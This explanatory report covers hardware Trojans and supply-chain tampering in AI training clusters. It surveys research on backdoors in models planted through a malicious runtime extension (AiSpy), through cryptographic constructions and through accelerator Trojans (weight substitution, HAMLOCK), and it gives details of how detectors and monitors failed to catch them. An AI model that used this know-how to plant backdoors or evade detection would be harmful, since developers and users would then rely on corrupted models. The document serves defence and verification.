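# Checking AI training hardware for Trojans and vulnerabilities before a model is trained

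## Hardware Trojans and the machines that train large models

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuitry during design or manufacture. The change stays inactive until some condition triggers it, and meanwhile the chip works normally. Engineers have studied hardware Trojans since the mid-2000s, mostly out of concern for military electronics and encryption chips, but Trojans could also affect the training of large AI models. The developer of a large language model runs thousands of accelerators (chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs) for weeks or months to produce a file of numbers that nobody can check by reading it. If the hardware computes something other than what the developer asked for, the file will contain the result, so it would be better to find the problem before training.

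### Trigger and payload

A typical hardware Trojan has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes a small example that University of Florida researchers hid in one component of an encryption circuit to test a checking tool. Its trigger was an exact sequence of three bytes in the data stream, and its payload leaked the secret key, bit by bit, through a status light on the chip.

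Three bytes can take 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) different values, so random data would have about a six in a hundred million chance of triggering this Trojan on each clock cycle. Help Net Security describes this as rare enough to slip through routine testing, which is true only because routine tests are short. A chip that ran on random data at a billion cycles a second would hit the sequence about sixty times every second. Software simulation of a design runs many thousands of times slower than the finished chip, and engineers choose its inputs to exercise the specification, not to find hidden triggers. Whether a check is likely to catch a rare trigger therefore depends on how many inputs it tries and how varied they are.

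A Trojan's trigger can be a pattern in the data, a counter that reaches a set value, or a signal from outside the chip. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always on. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) distinguishes *functional* Trojans, which add or remove transistors, gates or other components, from *parametric* ones, which leave the logic unchanged but weaken it physically, for instance by thinning a wire. A chip with a parametric Trojan makes errors or fails whenever the weakened part is under heavy load. Parts in a training cluster are under heavy load nearly all the time, so such a Trojan would probably cause faults early, and the owner would probably mistake the chip for an ordinary defective one.

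*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on neural-network accelerators, lists Trojans whose payloads leak information, flip bits or rewire gates so that the outputs are wrong, or drain a device's battery until it is useless. A training cluster has no battery to drain, but a Trojan could still stop its machines from working, which operators would notice. A leak of the weights or the training data is harder to notice. Wrong arithmetic matters most for whether the finished model can be trusted, because the training run can finish without anyone noticing the errors.

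### Neither a vulnerability nor a defect

People often confuse Trojans with vulnerabilities and defects, which can also make hardware misbehave. A vulnerability is an unintended weakness in hardware or firmware (the software built into a device) that an attacker can use. A defect is an accidental physical fault.

Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws that became public in 2018, are the standard examples of a vulnerability. A Semiconductor Engineering article from around 2019 describes them as legitimate functions that an attacker can misuse in the right conditions. The processors saved time by working ahead on instructions they might need, and their makers had not realised what this could expose. GPUs are vulnerable too. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU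 memory. They used a Rowhammer attack, in which activity in some memory cells disturbs the cells next to them, and nobody had planted anything in the GPU. Osborne lists this attack with firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips as reasons to distrust silicon. They are good reasons, but a hardware Trojan is different from all of these.

A wrong result looks the same whether a manufacturing defect, a vulnerability or a Trojan caused it. Defects can cause silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error signal, which is also what a Trojan's designer would aim for. A manufacturing defect occurs at a random place in one chip, and replacing the chip fixes the problem. Someone who plants a Trojan chooses a place to evade the tests, and if they altered the design or the masks (the stencils a factory uses to print its wafers), every chip from that source has the Trojan, including any replacement.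 Vulnerabilities also occur in every copy of a product, but the maker will usually help to fix them, often with a software update that slows the chip somewhat. *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on defeating Trojan detectors, points out that no update can remove a Trojan from silicon.

### How an accelerator reaches the data centre

Engineers at a design house begin an accelerator by writing design code (usually called RTL) that describes the chip's logic, and they add circuit blocks licensed from other companies. Help Net Security notes that a single processor can contain components from a range of suppliers, some of whom the buyer may never deal with. Software then turns the design code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. More software arranges the gates and wires into a layout, a geometric drawing of the chip in a format called GDSII. Most design houses don't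 own an advanced factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, which makes chips from other companies' drawings. A packaging firm mounts the finished piece of silicon, called the die, together with stacks of memory from another manufacturer. A server maker solders or plugs the package into a board, which is then sent to the data centre.

People can tamper with hardware at every point before it reaches its owner. Someone is also in a position to notice at each point, but it is seldom the owner.

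| Stage | Who could alter the product | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed blocks | The supplier, or one of its engineers | The design house, if the licence lets it read the block |
| Design code | An engineer at the design house | The design house's validation team |
| Netlist | Whoever controls the design software or the computers that run it | The design house, by comparing netlist and design code |
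| Layout | The layout team, or an intruder who reaches the file on its way to the foundry | The design house, until the file leaves its hands |
| Foundry | The foundry, a rogue process engineer, or an intruder in its file store | The design house, by cutting open sample chips |
| Packaging and testing | A firm that substitutes a die, or a tester who waves chips through | The design house, with tests of its own |
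| Server assembly | The board maker, its component suppliers, or anyone who handles the shipment | The server maker, and the buyer on delivery |
| Data centre | Technicians, the cloud operator, or intruders who exploit firmware | The owner or operator |

Opinions differ on which part of the supply chain poses the greatest threat. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ranks the designer first. On its scale from 0 to 10, a conspiracy of the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who joins outside blocks to the design) scores 10. The threat falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores express a ranking and are not based on measurements. The paper argues that a designer knows the chip well enough to choose a trigger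 that tests will rarely activate, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where an inspector can find it more easily.

The second half of that argument is weaker than it looks. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who adds nothing to the chip but replaces one standard cell, a ready-made piece of logic from the foundry's library, with a different cell from the same library. One person with access to the files could do this, and the rest of the factory would unknowingly carry out the substitution. They consider only swapped cells partly because they see no practical defence against an attacker with unlimited control of manufacture, which the foundry as a whole would have.

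Sources also disagree about when an attacker can insert a Trojan. Rekhi and colleagues hold that this is possible only before the chip is packaged, during design, integration or manufacturing. They still call testing critical, because a corrupt test stage would let altered chips into the market. The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* lists attacks at the testing and distribution stages as well. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. After packaging, a die's circuitry is very hard to change, but someone in a warehouse can still swap the whole chip for another, and a board maker can add a component beside it. Under the definition used here, the added component is not a hardware Trojan, because it leaves the chip's own circuitry unchanged. The cluster's owner still has to check for both Trojans and added components.

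### What a training cluster does with its hardware

The accelerators are only part of the training platform. Each accelerator has its own fast memory, and a server usually holds several, joined by short high-speed links. Host processors, which are ordinary CPUs with ordinary memory, load the data and control what the accelerators run. Network cards, cables and switches connect the servers, and storage machines hold the training text and saved copies of the model. Other chips have little to do with the model itself. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer that lets administrators manage a server remotely, and a data processing unit (DPU) is a system on a chip that helps run the data centre. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026) reports a demonstration in which control of a DPU was enough to read and modify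 the memory of a machine running a model. Nearly all of these parts run firmware.

Lee and colleagues make a similar point about the host processor. Because it sends work to the accelerators, an attacker who gains full control of it may be able to reach the data without attacking an accelerator, and even a flawless GPU then offers little protection.

Training a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, means repeating one short step an enormous number of times. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each step, the model processes some text and predicts every next word or word fragment, and training adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. Each step has four parts.

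The *forward pass* makes the predictions. Host processors fetch text from storage and send it to the accelerators as numbers. The accelerators' matrix circuits multiply these numbers by the weights of the first layer, pass the results to the second layer, and so on to the last, while the accelerators' memory holds the weights and intermediate results. The final output is a probability for every possible next fragment. The error, or loss, for one prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually followed, so the loss is zero when *p* is 1.

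The *backward pass* runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It uses the same matrix circuits as the forward pass but needs roughly twice as much arithmetic. It also needs the intermediate results from the forward pass, so a memory error between the two passes can corrupt a gradient even when every multiplication is correct.

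In the simplest arrangement, each of *N* accelerators has a full copy of the model and computes its own gradient *g*ᵢ from different text. Every accelerator then needs the same average of these gradients, *ḡ* = (*g*₁ + … + *g*_N)/*N*. The data travels over the links inside the servers and the network between them. The accelerators do the additions, with help from the switches in some clusters.

The last part of the step is the *weight update*. Each accelerator changes its copy of the weights by the rule *w* ← *w* − *η ḡ*, where *η* is a small number called the learning rate. (Most training programs use a more elaborate rule that also uses running averages of past gradients, stored in the accelerator's memory.) All copies now hold the same new weights, and the next step begins.

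If tampering shifts one accelerator's gradient by an amount *e*, averaging over *N* accelerators reduces the error to *e*/*N*, which may be very little in a cluster of ten thousand. But every copy of the model is updated with that small error, and the next training step starts from the altered weights. Averaging also dilutes errors less when a model is too large for one accelerator, as the largest models are. Developers then split each copy across many chips, and a wrong intermediate result passes from one chip to the next without being averaged.

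Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, lacks this feedback. The weights stay fixed, so a temporary fault in the arithmetic spoils an answer without changing the model. The survey by Lee and colleagues covers only inference accelerators. *HAMLOCK* (2025), a paper on an attack that combines a Trojan with a manipulated model, covers small custom chips for edge devices and excludes commercial GPUs. Both papers' accounts of how a Trojan gets into a chip also apply to training clusters, but new evidence is needed before their accounts of its effects on a model can be applied to training.

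### Why the owner has nothing to compare with

The obvious way to find an alteration is to compare the chip with a golden reference, which is a chip or design known to be clean. According to *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021), almost all techniques for finding Trojans inserted at the foundry in finished chips need a golden design, golden measurements (of power consumption, for example), or special circuitry that the designers added beforehand. Methods that check a design for Trojans inserted by an untrusted design house need the design itself.

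A cluster owner who buys accelerators normally has no access to the design code, netlist or layout, which are among a chip maker's most valuable secrets. *HOACS* (2024), a paper on protecting bought-in processors, argues that off-the-shelf chips are convenient because the customer has no part in their design or fabrication, and that for the same reason the customer can trust nobody in the supply chain. A company that designs its own accelerators is better off because it has the design, but it still has to trust the foundry and the suppliers of its licensed blocks.

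To make a golden chip to compare the others with, the owner would need to examine one chip thoroughly, which requires the layout and usually destroys the chip. Inspectors grind or etch the silicon away and photograph it under an electron microscope, so, as Dorschel and colleagues explain, they can't check every chip in a delivery this way. X-ray methods could in theory leave the chip whole, but so far they either need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, or offer limited resolution.

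Unlike most buyers of chips, the owner has thousands of supposedly identical ones to compare. If one chip gives a different answer to the same calculation, it is suspect. This comparison is good at finding defective chips, and it might find a Trojan that someone put into a few units. It can't find a Trojan in the common design, because every chip would have the same trigger and payload and produce the same results.

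### What anyone has found so far

No confirmed case of a hardware Trojan in a commercial AI accelerator is publicly known. China's government has alleged that Nvidia's H20 accelerator contains a backdoor, but this is unconfirmed.

The record for other commercial chips is almost as empty. Schneier (2018), in *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*, reprinted the abstract of a paper from about 2013, which states that there were no known reports of hardware Trojans in practice. About six years after that paper, Ben Levine, a hardware security product manager at the chip company Rambus, told Semiconductor Engineering that to his knowledge nobody had found one in the field. Tech Design Forum's undated guide, *Hardware trojan attacks and countermeasures*, also reports no known public case in which someone deployed a Trojan without the chip designer's knowledge. The cases it does describe are backdoors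 that designers added themselves and protected badly.

Two stories often come up in discussions of hardware Trojans. *ATTRITION* cites researchers who found a "backdoor" in a military-grade chip, but the manufacturer disputed the claim, and the chip was not an AI accelerator. In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that someone had hidden tiny spy chips on Supermicro server boards. Government security agencies on both sides of the Atlantic said they could find no evidence of this, according to New Electronics' *Trust no-one*, and Semiconductor Engineering adds that an outside investigator found none on the boards either. Even if Bloomberg was right, its report described an extra component on a board, not a change to a processor's circuitry.

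One explanation for the lack of recorded attacks is that they are too difficult. The industry people who spoke to Semiconductor Engineering mostly took this view. Jim McGregor of the analysis firm Tirias Research thought a Trojan would need a large conspiracy to get past design, test and system design. Brent Wilson of the chip maker ON Semiconductor expected tests to show any change in a chip's logic or electrical resistance. But the attack that Dorschel and colleagues describe needs only one person with access to the files, and Lee and colleagues note that a carefully designed Trojan can evade functional tests because it rarely acts.

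The other explanation for the absence of known cases is that hardly anyone is able to look for these Trojans. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) states that Trojans in GPUs or TPUs could corrupt models or insert backdoors into them, but it cites only academic work for this. For software, it cites real incidents: a malicious package that posed as a component of the PyTorch training library in late 2022, and more than a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. Anyone who suspects a software package can download and inspect it within hours. Inspecting an accelerator that thoroughly requires an electron microscope, a spare chip to destroy, and the chip's layout, which its maker will not share. The absence of known cases is therefore some evidence that such Trojans are rare, but not strong evidence, and it does not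 show that a particular delivery is clean.

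## What tampering during training leaves in the finished model

Replacing a faulty accelerator stops its errors in inference but can't undo errors made in training, because these are already part of the weights. Developers copy those weights to thousands of other machines, sell access to them or publish them, and fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller dataset) to make new models. Every copy contains whatever the tampering changed, even if the machines running it are clean.

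Training tends to correct errors that make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, because it moves the weights towards values that lower the loss. Many accidental errors in gradients probably disappear this way. A model backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is harder to remove. If the trigger never occurs in the rest of the training data, the backdoor has almost no effect on the loss, and the gradient contains nothing that would remove it. Further training can still damage the backdoor by accident, since it changes the same weights for other reasons.

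### One poisoned image

The usual way to create a model backdoor is data poisoning. An attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer, and the model learns to connect the two. This normally takes many examples. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether malicious software inside the training system could reduce the number to one.

AiSpy is an extension to a runtime, the software that runs a model's calculations on the hardware. Developers install such extensions from public package collections to make training faster. The attack also needs an accomplice, who slips a marked image into the training data and later shows the finished model an image with the trigger. During training, AiSpy detects the marked image and makes it count far more than the others.

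Rahaman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on three public labelled image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. They tried two triggers, a visible white square and a slight warping of the whole image. As a control, they trained on the same poisoned data without AiSpy. The table shows the share of triggered images that the finished model put in the attacker's chosen class after training with a single poisoned image, averaged over three runs.

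| Dataset | Square, without AiSpy | Square, with AiSpy | Warp, without AiSpy | Warp, with AiSpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

Rahaman and colleagues summarise the attack's success rate as over 97% on all three datasets, but only the CIFAR-10 results are that high. The overstatement hardly matters, because the attack still did far better than the controls. Without AiSpy, poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-10 gave success rates of 0.9% for the square and 10.1% for the warp. With AiSpy, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points, so a normal accuracy test would probably not have raised suspicion.

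They then tried to find the attack with existing tools. SPECTRE and TED, two filters that search training data for poisoned examples, found most of the white-square images when these made up at least 2.5% of the data. They found almost none at 0.5% and always missed the single image. (Only SPECTRE ran on ImageNet, because TED does not scale to a dataset of that size.)

Three defenses applied to the finished model also failed against the warp. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that pushes images into a given class, and flags a model if one class needs an unusually small change. It gave the backdoored models scores of 1.1 to 1.4, about the same as clean ones and well below its alarm threshold of 2. STRIP, which looks for triggered inputs, also gave similar results for clean and backdoored models. Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor by deleting parts of the network that ordinary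 images don't use, but the trigger still worked more than 97% of the time afterwards. However, the warp's inventors designed it to evade these three tools, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that AiSpy does not hide the simpler white square from the tools.

Five malware scanners did not flag AiSpy itself. Rahaman and colleagues explain that public scanning rules don't cover malicious runtime extensions, so the scanners were not a hard test for AiSpy. A monitor that used summaries of timing and of the network's intermediate results did no better than guessing.

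The results above are for image classifiers, but AiSpy was also used against language models, including LLaMA-2-7B, a transformer with seven billion weights. AiSpy hid 14 bits in the weights that recorded training settings such as the learning rate. The accomplice recovered every bit in all 57 runs, and the message survived 200 further passes through clean training data. In another version, the models learned to answer certain harmless-looking questions with code words. That behaviour lasted through five passes of clean fine-tuning and began to fade after ten. Clean fine-tuning can therefore remove some backdoors, but if AiSpy is still installed it can put them back at the end, so the owner would need to fine-tune on separate machines. These tests involved fine-tuning existing models, and nobody has run AiSpy in the months-long training of a large model from scratch.

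### How much of this a chip could do

AiSpy is software, and Rahaman and colleagues report no hardware experiment. They suggest that a Trojan in an accelerator could do the same with a negligible effect on the chip's size, power use and speed, but they leave this to future work. A chip would have access to much less information than AiSpy does.

An extension to ONNX Runtime, which they used, can read and identify the inputs, labels, intermediate results, gradients and weights, and can also read the current training step number. By contrast, an accelerator's matrix circuits receive two blocks of numbers and return their product. The blocks don't indicate whether they contain weights or gradients, or which layer they belong to.

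Language models add further obstacles. Text reaches the accelerator as numbers that stand for word fragments, and the developer may choose the numbering years after the chip's design is finished. A single multiplication usually sums the gradient contributions of many pieces of text, so a circuit could not easily pick out one of them. AiSpy also kept information between training steps, and matrix circuits have little memory of their own for that.

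A Trojan could avoid these obstacles by giving an intruder control of the host processor, where the intruder could install something like AiSpy. A Trojan that only corrupts or leaks numbers does not need to tell them apart. AiSpy is therefore good evidence of how much a component with the right information can do to a model, but it does little to show that an accelerator could get that information.

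### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would escape the tools that missed AiSpy no matter how much those tools improved, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" considers classifiers that answer +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer produces a classifier *h* and a secret key *k*. With the key, the trainer can turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ for which *h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*). The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient program can tell *h* from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing. In the black-box version of this definition, the program can only send inputs to the classifier and see its answers. In the white-box version,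 it also gets all the weights and the training data.

A dishonest trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any model if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and most of cryptography depends on them. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature to the model, and an input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights may notice the check, but without the key they can't find an input that passes it.

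The white-box proof covers much simpler models, with a single hidden layer. One of them is

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ),

where ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in *g*ᵢ and *x*. The *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the *w*ᵢ. The dishonest trainer uses the correct data and the correct algorithm, but chooses *g*ᵢ that appear random and for which ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is nearly always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to *x* then shifts each cosine by half a cycle. This reverses its sign, and with it the sign of the answer. To tell these *g*ᵢ from truly random ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as the lattice problems behind newer encryption methods.

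Transformers are different because training adjusts all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor in a network's starting weights could survive such training. They also show that a dishonest trainer can rewrite any finished network, with little increase in size, so that gradient descent (the repeated small updates used in training) no longer changes it. Fine-tuning would then leave any backdoor in it unchanged.

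Their white-box attack requires control of only the random numbers, and they propose that the client supply these. A cluster owner could easily do something similar. Training programs normally use a fixed formula to generate the starting weights from a short number called the seed. The owner can choose the seed, generate the weights again on another make of machine, and compare the two sets before the first training step. This would not catch a Trojan that acts only after the comparison.

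Much of the work since 2022 has tried to make such backdoors more practical. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026) built the cosine version with two ordinary Python libraries and found no difference between clean and backdoored models in statistical tests. They did not reproduce the hardness argument, and passing a set of tests is much weaker evidence of undetectability than a proof.

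An attacker probably would not want this backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently do better at fooling the model than the person who has it. They describe a backdoor for deeper networks whose key does give its owner an advantage, because it lets them find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell such a network from a clean one. The proof requires a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Language models normally train their first layer, so the proof does not apply to them.

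Two other groups worked on common kinds of image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove that an inspector can't tell their backdoored classifiers from clean ones with random noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training doesn't produce these noisy classifiers. An inspector might be able to notice the noise, and then the proof would be of little use to an attacker. Eggen and colleagues present their own backdoor, but only conjecture that it is undetectable.

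Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 proof about undetectable backdoors in language models, but it requires even the clean models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which ordinary models don't have. Eggen and colleagues describe another backdoor, for transformers, whose trigger nobody can find without the key, although an inspector may be able to detect that the model has been altered. None of this work proves that an undetectable backdoor can exist in a large language model after ordinary training.

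### Inspecting the model instead of the hardware

Since full undetectability is unproven for such models, the owner of a cluster might skip the hardware checks and inspect the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives this plan some support. If the rule that separates trigger inputs from ordinary ones reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model must have learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by the same training procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

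Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models received lists of 16 numbers and had to give a fixed response when the number at one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 trigger examples, they classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly. A defender with the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. Kaneko then used a rule that depended on all 16 numbers and a secret set of multipliers. The models memorised many of their training examples, but both they and the defender did no better than chance on new lists.

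The defender in these tests started with labelled examples of the trigger, which the owner of a real model would not have. Kaneko also used a search tool to look for likely triggers. This worked when the trigger combined a few strings and mostly failed when it combined ten. Even then, the tool was given the response that the attacker wanted, which a real defender usually would not know. More importantly for hardware, the proof does not cover an attacker who tampers with the random numbers or changes the weights directly, which a chip that calculates the weight updates could do.

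The owner would also have to inspect more than one version of the model. Developers often quantise a finished model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper machines. Smith and Ingram cite research in which quantisation itself activates malicious behaviour, so an inspection of the original could miss it. If the inspection runs on the cluster that trained the model, its results depend on the same suspect hardware.

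Inspecting the finished model can reveal a backdoor only after the training run is over. A three-day hardware check before a ninety-day run would add about 3% to the machine time. An owner who discovers a backdoor after the run may lose all ninety days, and still has to find out whether it came from the data, the software or a chip. If it came from a chip, training again on the same machines could put it back. This is the main reason to check the hardware first, even though the check will miss a Trojan that stays inactive during it. Inspecting the model afterwards is still worthwhile because it can reveal poisoned data, which no hardware check would find.

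The owner can also check for tampering during training. Rahaman and colleagues suggest repeating a sample of training steps on an independent system and comparing the results. Different makes of chip round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow for small discrepancies. An attacker could try to keep the effects of tampering within that allowance.

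## Trojans demonstrated in neural-network accelerators

AiSpy, the runtime extension that Rahaman and colleagues built, tampered with training from software. Other research groups have designed Trojans for the accelerator itself, and some have run them on real boards, but all of these Trojans attack inference, making the chip give wrong answers when it runs an already trained model.

Clements and Lao (2018) say in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* that they were the first to propose such attacks. They imagined a company that sends a factory the chip design for one particular trained network, perhaps with the weights wired into the circuitry. An attacker in the supply chain could then read the whole model, though not the training or test data. The attacker picks a single input, such as one picture, and alters a few neurons (the units of a layer, each of which outputs one number)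 so that the chip mislabels that input.

The tests used two seven-layer image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small photographs (CIFAR-10). The attack worked on 95% to 100% of the chosen pictures, depending on the layer altered, and predictions for the test data did not change. The unchanged predictions are less impressive than they sound, because only one picture activated each Trojan, and if that picture came from the test set, it was removed before testing.

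In Clements and Lao's results, altering 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer was enough to give a picture any wrong label. Giving a realistic picture a label of the attacker's choice took 0.39%, or about 23 of the layer's 5,880 neurons, though their abstract gives the 0.03% figure for a chosen label. More importantly, they simulated the attack on ordinary GPUs and only sketched the circuits. They expected power measurements and similar checks to miss the Trojan because it altered so few neurons, but they hadn't built a circuit to test this on.

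### Swapping weights inside a commercial accelerator

A maker of general-purpose accelerators doesn't know which models its customers will run, and often the model doesn't exist yet when the chip is made. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) got around this problem with a Trojan that does nothing until someone programs it for a particular model.

The attacker therefore needs access twice. First, a designer, a supplier of circuit blocks, the manufacturer or someone who intercepts the design files adds the Trojan. Later, the attacker gets access to a finished product, copies its model, works out which weights to change, and loads the new values into the Trojan. Warnecke and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which an attacker could reach in a workshop or through a software update. The Trojan then substitutes the new values as the weights travel from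 memory into the accelerator. The model file and the copy in memory do not change, so a checksum or scan of either would not detect the substitution.

The researchers built the Trojan into Xilinx's Vitis AI accelerator, a commercial design for inference. It runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry users can reconfigure after manufacture. The Trojan targeted VGG-16, a standard image classifier, which the researchers had trained on German traffic signs. The attacker in this scenario has no training data, so the researchers made the backdoor with 30 photographs of stop signs from their own city. The backdoor was meant to make the model classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when the stop sign carried a pattern that covered 6.25% of the image.

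In software, changing seven weights was enough for the backdoor to succeed 90% of the time. But the accelerator stores weights as 8-bit numbers, and the rounding weakened the backdoor. On the board, the success rate levelled off at about 83% as the researchers changed more weights. They settled on 30 changes, which fooled the classifier 78.15% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model after rounding.

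Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage fits the roughly 44,000 weights of the last layer, the only layer they changed. The whole network has millions of weights, so the true share of the model's parameters is far smaller.

The Trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and added no running time. An owner without a clean version for comparison could not detect it from the circuit's size or running time. Warnecke and colleagues think the only practical way to find the Trojan is to reverse-engineer the circuit, which they believe most people cannot do.

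They do mention that it would be easier to run the same 8-bit model in software and compare its outputs with the accelerator's, but they did not try this. They expect the comparison to reveal discrepancies but not to identify the trigger. It may work better than they suggest, because the Trojan, once programmed, replaces the weights for every image, even those without the pattern. Comparing labels would show little without triggered images, but comparing the raw scores behind the labels would probably show small differences on ordinary images too. Even a small difference would be suspicious, because whole-number arithmetic should give identical results in software and hardware. On GPUs, which mostly train with floating-point numbers, the allowance for rounding could hide such a difference.

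Using an FPGA also made one part of the attack easier. Warnecke and colleagues loaded the new weights by reconfiguring the chip, which nobody can do with a GPU or a TPU. A Trojan in a fixed chip would need a separate channel for the attacker to program it, and they did not build one. They argue that the attack would carry over easily to Google's TPU because its architecture is similar, but the channel would add circuitry, and using it would give the owner another chance to detect the attack.

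### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

Warnecke and colleagues put the whole backdoor in the hardware. The attack in *HAMLOCK* (USENIX Security 2026) needs less circuitry because part of the backdoor is in the model. The attacker changes the weights of one to three neurons so that they give unusually high outputs when an image contains the trigger, a three-by-three-pixel square. The model still classifies the image correctly on an unaltered chip. On the altered chip, a small circuit detects the high outputs and raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

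This attack requires more access than the Xilinx attack. The attacker is a hardware vendor who receives the customer's model, can change its weights, and controls both the chip and the software that assigns the model's neurons to circuits. The three-neuron version also needs some ordinary images, and the researchers used 100.

The tests covered three image classifiers (LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet. Altering one neuron gave every triggered image the wrong label, and altering three had a success rate of 93% to 100%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. Without the Trojan, the classifiers put at most 0.6% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen class.

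Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two tools that look for tampered models, flagged none of these. Neural Cleanse, which also missed AiSpy's warped images, searches for a small image change that does not exist in this model until the chip adds its part. MNTD looks for statistical signs of tampering. Both tools also missed DFBA, a conventional backdoor that the researchers used for comparison, so these failures are only weak evidence that splitting the attack makes it harder to detect.

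Detectors that look for triggered images give better evidence. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it examined in the split attack | Conventional backdoor | Split attack |
|---|---|---|---|
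| IBD-PSC | The model alone | 0.99 | 0.48–0.50 |
| TED | The model alone | 0.89 | 0.50–0.51 |
| STRIP | The model on the altered chip | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BBCal | The model on the altered chip | 0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |

IBD-PSC and TED detected the conventional backdoor but missed the split one, because the model on its own processes a triggered image like any other. STRIP and BBCal were run on the complete system with the Trojan active and missed the split backdoor, but they also missed the conventional one. Nobody has tested the complete system with a detector that works against conventional backdoors.

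*HAMLOCK* rules out that test because IBD-PSC and TED need access to the model's internals, which is hardly possible once the model is inside a sealed edge device. But programs on a GPU can normally save the output of any layer, so the owner of a training cluster could run such detectors on the suspect hardware, or compare the saved outputs with those from another make of chip.

Retraining did not remove the split backdoor. In the retraining and pruning tests, the version with one neuron kept a 100% success rate, while the version with three neurons fell to about 90% in the worst case. The researchers nevertheless report a 100% success rate in every test. They explain that the model already labels triggered images correctly, so these images serve as useful examples in retraining and can even strengthen the signal.

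The hardware evidence is much more limited. The researchers used commercial design software to generate the circuits for a 45-nanometre process, and they report no test on a physical chip. The software estimated that the Trojan added at most 0.1% to an accelerator's area and 3.4% to its power use. The abstract calls the Trojan undetectable, but the researchers ran no hardware tests. They argued instead that testers could not try enough inputs to trigger it, and that ordinary differences between chips would hide its power use.

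The second argument would be stronger for a data-centre chip. The 3.4% comes from an accelerator that uses less than a milliwatt, and the Trojan uses about 24 microwatts. That would be one part in thirty million of the power used by a 700-watt training accelerator. A Trojan for such a chip would probably need more circuitry, since the chip does many calculations at once. But it could be thousands of times larger before anyone noticed the extra power.

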